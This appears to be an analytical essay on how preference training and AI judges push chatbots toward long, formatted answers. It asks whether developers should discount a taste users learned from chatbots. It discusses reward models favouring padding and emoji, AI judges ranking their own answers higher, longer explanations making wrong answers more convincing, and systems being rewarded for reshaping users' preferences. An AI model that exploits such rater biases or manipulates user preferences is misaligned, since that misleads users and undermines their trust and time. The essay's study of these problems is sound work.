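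Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, examined cases where AI judges disagreed with people about answers to questions that call for an explanation. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its 419 disagreements, or 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 57%. Llama 4 Scout was nearly balanced at 54%. These preferences are modest. GPT-4o was neutral in Soumik's test, and the results probably differ because ordinary long answers contain things that padded ones do not.

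Newer AI judges may even penalise padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, with one answer in each pair clearer than the other. When the clearer answer was padded, all five models chose the other answer noticeably more often. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding. The instructions told every judge to ignore length, so the newer models may have overcorrected, or they may have reasonably judged that the padding made a clear answer worse. They might behave differently without that instruction.

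Formatting is a bigger concern. Soumik gave the five judges pairs with the same content, one version in markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o was again the exception at 53%. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Two people and 30 pairs are weak evidence of what people want, and participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favoured structure about as strongly as these judges did. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so their results don't show whether the newest judges have also lost this preference.

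Emoji show more clearly how a judge model's preferences can differ from users'. When Zhang and colleagues compared answers with and without emoji, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emoji 87% of the time, counting ties as half. They found no such preference among Arena voters. A company that trained a chatbot on GPT-4 Turbo's judgements could have filled its answers with emoji that few users had asked for, and some users might have grown to like them.

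AI judges could also preserve a style once a chatbot has it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, even when the judges were not told which model wrote each answer. If this is partly because the style is familiar, a company that uses its current chatbot to judge its successor's answers will tend to pass that style on, whether or not users like it. However, the study did not isolate the effect of style, and a model might also rank its own answers higher because it agrees with their medical content.

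### What slows the growth

At 240 words a minute, a 480-word answer takes two minutes to read and a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds. The extra reading time should eventually put people off long answers, but it restrains training only if it affects their votes. Someone who glances at two answers and picks the fuller one has spent almost no time on either. Someone who needs an answer to finish a task is more likely to notice the extra time, and may complain, ask for a shorter version or switch to another chatbot. Reading time gives AI judges no such reason to prefer shorter answers.

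Companies also pay for the extra words. Willison noted that in 2025 OpenAI charged developers $15 per million tokens of output for the model then used in ChatGPT. At that price, 180 extra words cost about a third of a cent, or $3.6 million over a billion answers. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower. That is enough to make a company think about length, but probably not enough to make it give up longer answers if users clearly prefer them.

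A more direct remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts points from an answer's score as it gets longer. In the equations this reduces the overshoot, but experimental results have been uneven. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length, training failed to improve the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, the average answer fell from 94 tokens to 72, still longer than the original 59, and AI judges preferred the penalised answers to the unpenalised ones only 44% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty shortened the final answers by about 1%, from 1,709 characters to 1,689, and a version of the training method with a built-in length correction shortened them to 1,613.

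Changing the preference data can work better. Singhal and colleagues balanced each of their three datasets so that, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, with mixed results. On technical questions, the trained model's answers were shorter than the original model's (148 tokens instead of 203), and AI judges preferred them to the answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. But the reward model trained on the balanced WebGPT data was barely better than guessing, perhaps because those comparisons had little besides length for it to learn.

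Kim and colleagues tried to keep the whole mix of preferences stable. GPT-4o first inferred why people had chosen each answer in the original data, such as for its clarity, conciseness or format. A second program then assigned these reasons to new questions in the same proportions, and the chatbot received matching instructions before it answered. If conciseness had decided a tenth of the original choices, it would guide a tenth of the new answers, and a more common preference would not displace it. After four rounds, the answers averaged 1,187 characters and did slightly better than the others in comparisons that corrected for length. The method depends on GPT-4o guessing people's reasons correctly.

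Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer two scores, one for quality and one for format. The two scores together had to predict which answer in each pair had won, but the training discouraged the quality score from rising with the amount of bold text or the number of lists. When only the quality score was used, the reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to about 53%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, with little loss of accuracy on other tests. Deleting every pair that contained formatted answers also removed these preferences, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

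Corrections can go too far. If a penalty pushes answers 30 words below what users want, the same equations predict that their taste will fall to 240 words and the answers to 210. Users would then vote for shorter answers than they originally liked, and the company might conclude that they had preferred short answers from the start.

Developers can also decide to make a model use less of a style. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, it included "Fewer emojis" in its short list of improvements. Willison noted that the new version took second place on Arena. Using fewer emojis evidently did not ruin the model's standing with voters, though it had also improved at coding and following instructions.

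Finally, users may tire of the style. In the model this makes *c* negative, because people who get more words than they want come to want fewer. With *c* at −0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, users end up wanting 240 words and getting 300, which is the length they wanted before they used a chatbot.

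## Whether developers should discount a learned taste

If a company finds that its users have come to like long answers through using its chatbots, it has to decide how much their votes for those answers should count. It can treat the preference as a bias that hides which answer is better and remove the effect of style from the score, as Arena's default ranking does, or it can treat the preference as part of what users want and leave the effect in.

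The company could also try to remove only the part of the preference that people learned from chatbots. Suppose longer answers win 60% of the votes, a lead of about 0.41 points on a reward model's scale, and the company knows that 0.20 of this comes from useful content, 0.10 from a prior taste and 0.11 from a learned one. Removing the whole effect of length would leave the longer answer winning half the time, while removing only the learned part would leave a lead of 0.30 points, or 57% of the votes. But no company knows the split, and one that guessed badly and subtracted 0.25 would leave a lead of 0.16 points, less than the 0.20 that comes from useful content.

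Style is easier to ignore in a leaderboard than in training. People choosing between models may only want to know which is most capable, since they can shorten the answers with a line of instructions. But a chatbot has to write answers of some length, and if the reward model gives no weight to length, something else in training will determine it, such as the example answers that the model learned to imitate.

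### The argument and its weak points

The case for discounting is short:

1. Earlier chatbots produced the taste.
2. A product's success in shaping people's taste is no evidence that the product is good.
3. So votes that rest on the taste should count for less.

People who have spent a year with an effusive chatbot, or with a terse one, may vote for the style they are used to, so their votes could partly repeat the developer's original decision. Similarly, after a year at a canteen that salts its soup heavily, regulars may find ordinary soup bland and vote for the salty kind, while regulars at a canteen that uses little salt might vote the other way.

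The conclusion follows only if votes matter as evidence of which answer is better, an assumption the argument leaves out. If the cook only wants to know what the regulars will enjoy tomorrow, how they came to like salt doesn't matter. Companies want to use the same vote both to judge which answer is better and to predict what users will like, which causes much of the difficulty.

The claim that chatbots produced the taste is also far from established. Askers on Yahoo Answers were choosing longer replies in 2008, and nobody has measured how much chatbots added to that preference. Even if the rest of the argument is right, it justifies discounting only what chatbots added.

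Most tastes are learned, including good ones. People learn to like coffee and opera, and some chatbot users have presumably learned from earlier chatbots to expect links to sources. Few people would want developers to discount that expectation. A product's popularity among people it has influenced may be poor evidence of its quality, but it doesn't count against the product. If two answers are equally accurate and equally quick to use, giving someone the one they like better does them some good.

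The burden a taste places on the person who has it therefore matters. At 240 words a minute, reading ten 480-word answers a day instead of ten 300-word ones would take about 45 extra hours a year. A liking for bold text places almost no burden on the reader. So developers have more reason to resist a learned taste for length than one for formatting, although a learned taste for formatting is more plausible.

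Regular users may also have learned to find things faster in bulleted answers. If so, a company that discounts their votes for bullets could slow them down. Similarly, people type faster on a keyboard layout they are used to, so a manufacturer would be wrong to rearrange the letters on the grounds that people like the layout only out of habit. This is a reason to keep the format for people who are used to it, though newcomers might do equally well with another.

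A cue that misleads people about an answer's quality is a problem no matter how they came to rely on it. In Steyvers and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their ability to spot errors. Suppose a chatbot is right 70 times in 100, and its users act on an answer without checking when they feel at least 80% sure of it. If longer explanations raise their confidence from 75% to 85%, they stop checking and act on all 100 answers, including the 30 wrong ones.

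If those users also vote for the longer explanations, training on their votes will make wrong answers more convincing. The harm would be the same whether they learned to trust length from chatbots or at school. Subtracting points for length is a crude remedy, because some explanations need to be long. Testing whether the answers are right deals with the problem more directly.

The origin of a taste is a poor guide to whether it deserves weight, but it does affect how developers should interpret users' votes. If a company lengthens its answers in spring and its users vote for longer answers in autumn, the votes may look like independent support for the change even though the change helped cause them. A learned taste may also be easier to reverse, so a company with good reasons to write less could expect some of the complaints to fade as people got used to shorter answers. However, the company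 could also use that belief as an excuse to ignore justified complaints.

### Asking again two days later

A company can get past first impressions by asking people to rate an answer again once they have had a chance to use it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried this with eight people, who used a browser extension for two weeks. After a chat about a practical subject such as homework, shopping or travel, the extension prompted them to rate qualities such as trust and accuracy on a five-point scale. If they later opened an email that was on the same subject and shared enough words with the chat, the extension showed them the chat and prompted them to rate it again. It collected both sets of ratings for 71 chats, on average 44 hours apart.

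| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |

People also rated 15 answers as more harmful the second time and none as less harmful. Where ratings shifted mainly in one direction, they nearly always got worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). With eight people and five qualities to test, that fall could easily be due to chance. The second round of questions may also have encouraged doubts, since one participant told the researchers that the repeated surveys had made her more wary of flattering feedback.

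The interviews suggest that users can learn more about an answer after a delay. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, found parts of it confusing and turned to YouTube for help. What they learned could have changed their opinion of the answer without any change in their taste.

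A company could use Gebreegziabher and colleagues' method to study length and formatting, which they did not examine. Suppose an extra 100 words raised immediate ratings by 0.3 points but delayed ratings by only 0.1. The 0.2-point difference would be appeal that faded after people used the answer, and the company could reasonably discount it without knowing its cause. This would work better for misleading cues than for tastes, because someone who simply likes long answers may like the same answer just as much two days later.

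### The taste people had, have or would endorse

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI system should aim for when it can change the preferences it is meant to serve. The usual approach adds up rewards from one fixed scoring rule. They let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, so that the total over *H* steps is

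$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

*s*<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is what the system does, and *s*<sub>t+1</sub> is the resulting situation. The formula is incomplete until someone chooses which preferences (θ) to use for scoring. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he will come to want them if the system shows him some. No policy is best under both his original preferences and his changed ones. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

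The same structure applies to answer length. Suppose a week of short answers is worth 8 points and a week of long answers 5, judged by a user's original taste. Judged by the learned taste, short answers are worth 4 and long ones 10. The user starts with the original taste, and a week of long answers replaces it with the learned one.

| Taste that does the scoring | Ten weeks of short answers | Ten weeks of long answers |
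|---|---|---|
| The original taste | 80 | 50 |
| The taste the user has that week | 80 | 95 |
| The taste the user ends up with | 80 | 100 |

Short answers are better when judged by the user's original taste. Long answers are better when each week is judged by the user's taste at the time, because one disappointing week (5 points) leads to nine good ones (90 points in total). Their running total passes that of short answers in the third week. Even the first week of long answers looks good when judged by the user's final taste.

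This result depends on users with the learned taste enjoying long answers more than they used to enjoy short ones. Suppose instead that users with the learned taste give long answers 7 points and short ones 1. Ten weeks of long answers would then total 68 points, scored by users' taste at the time, and short answers would score higher. The gap between long and short answers is 6 points in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap, so even a company with perfect records of its users' votes could not tell which case it was in or whether it had made them happier.

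Carroll and colleagues warn that serving people's original taste can lock them into preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. Nobody recorded users' original taste in answer length well enough to serve it. A company that kept relying on votes from 2024 might be preserving a taste that its users had already learned from chatbots.

Retraining on fresh votes comes closer to serving users' current taste. Over a long enough period, that aim can reward a system for making users easier to please. Ordinary preference training mostly judges one answer at a time, so it offers little reward for planning such a change, and any learned taste is more likely to be a side effect. But focusing on the short term can also serve users badly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but loses readers' trust later. Similarly, a padded answer can win a vote and then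 waste the reader's time.

Another option that Carroll and colleagues consider is almost exactly the proposal to discount a learned taste. It scores each answer by the taste the person would have had if the system had never existed, so it still allows for changes that come from a new job or other reading. To estimate that taste for chatbots in general, a company would need people who don't use them, and there are few left. The company would also have to disregard good changes, such as users learning to expect sources. A stricter version forbids the system to change preferences at all. A chatbot can hardly avoid getting people used to some style, and in most of the paper's examples the only thing this rule permits is doing nothing.

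The most attractive target is the taste that people would endorse on reflection. To find it, a company could show users a short and a long version of the same answer, explain that the content is identical, give the reading time for each, and mention that habit may have affected their preference. It could then ask which version they want for the next month. Someone who still chose the long one would have a strong claim to get it, even if the taste came entirely from chatbots. But people may choose what they think they ought to like. Somebody also has to decide what counts as proper reflection, and Carroll and colleagues stress that choosing a correct standard is itself a value judgement.

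They also propose a test that avoids choosing between tastes: accept a system only if it is at least as good as having no system by every taste the person might have. If having no chatbot is worth 0 points, short and long answers both pass, so the test can't determine how long answers should be. It does encourage developers to look for options that are acceptable by both tastes. A short answer with a button for more detail might be worth 8 points by the original taste and 9 by the learned one, so the user would lose little by either measure.

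Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight aims they compare either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. That attitude seems reasonable for bullet points, where a wrong choice harms users far less than it harms Bob.

### What OpenAI says it wants

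OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked for succinct, well-organised answers and for judicious formatting that helps the reader to scan. It wanted longer answers for complicated topics, such as how a small claims court works, and shorter ones for small talk and simple factual questions. For example, a model asked for the capital of France was to name Paris without first discussing French cuisine and architecture. Users could override this guidance on style.

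The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Taken literally, this approach gives full weight to a learned taste, since it makes no exception for preferences that chatbots created.

Other parts of the document point towards reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises models for seeking immediate approval, but equally for deciding "privately" what someone "'really' wants". The model may raise considerations that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual view as the user's decision. Applied to length, this would let a model offer a shorter version, but not quietly impose one on somebody who had asked for detail.

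The new Spec is stricter about opinions than about style. Under it, Newsroom America reports, a model should not take a perspective merely because the user would probably like to hear it. The distinction is sensible if style affects only how much people enjoy reading, but less so if a longer explanation makes them trust a wrong answer. Mowshowitz similarly objects to the label "style guidance", because the deleted material included passages on curiosity and love of humanity, which he does not regard as matters of style.

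According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. For example, a request for two-sentence answers while cooking should not limit later answers to two sentences. Explicit instructions must also override preferences that the model infers from context.

These are aims, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully meet them. The company's product decisions have been more mixed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce more emoji in January 2025, then fewer emoji and simpler markdown two months later. In May 2026, OpenAI promised fewer answers that were too long or had too many bullets. So OpenAI sometimes moves against the style that tends to win votes, though the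 May note does not explain whether users' complaints or the company's own judgement prompted the change.

In August 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users in its experiments tended to prefer, but said it was still researching how to measure and describe such improvements in detail. A company that cannot identify what changed between two versions will struggle to tell whether users liked better content or a more appealing style, which can make a learned taste hard to discount.

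### House style, settings and fitted answers

With a fixed house style, the company picks one length and level of formatting for everyone. This can stop the cycle of votes and retraining, because the style no longer depends on the votes. But it also gives a few people at the company a lot of influence over what very many readers come to see as normal, and it serves minorities badly, such as the raters who prefer paragraphs to bullet points.

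Settings, which ChatGPT already has for tone, warmth and emoji, let those people opt out. A setting is probably better evidence of a considered preference than a vote, because the person chooses it deliberately and then lives with the result. Settings also limit how much one person's taste affects other people's answers. But many users never open the settings, so the company still has to choose a default. Settings also allow a learned taste to grow in individual users, because someone who picks long answers may get more used to them.

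Fitting each answer to its question is the default with the most in its favor. It matches the evidence that people care more about length when a question is complicated, and the company doesn't have to find one ideal length for questions as different as how to boil an egg and how to contest a will. Readers also see answers of varying lengths, which should make them less likely to come to expect any one length.

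The weakness is that someone must judge the fit. If the company trains a model to judge it from quick votes, the preference for long answers can return. Evidence from use would be a better guide. If 30% of people who get a 60-word answer about boiling an egg ask for more detail, the answer is probably too short. If hardly anyone does, and the eggs turn out well, a version three times as long adds little, even if it would win a side-by-side vote. Users who want the long version could ask for it or choose it in their settings, and the company would not need to know where they had acquired the taste.
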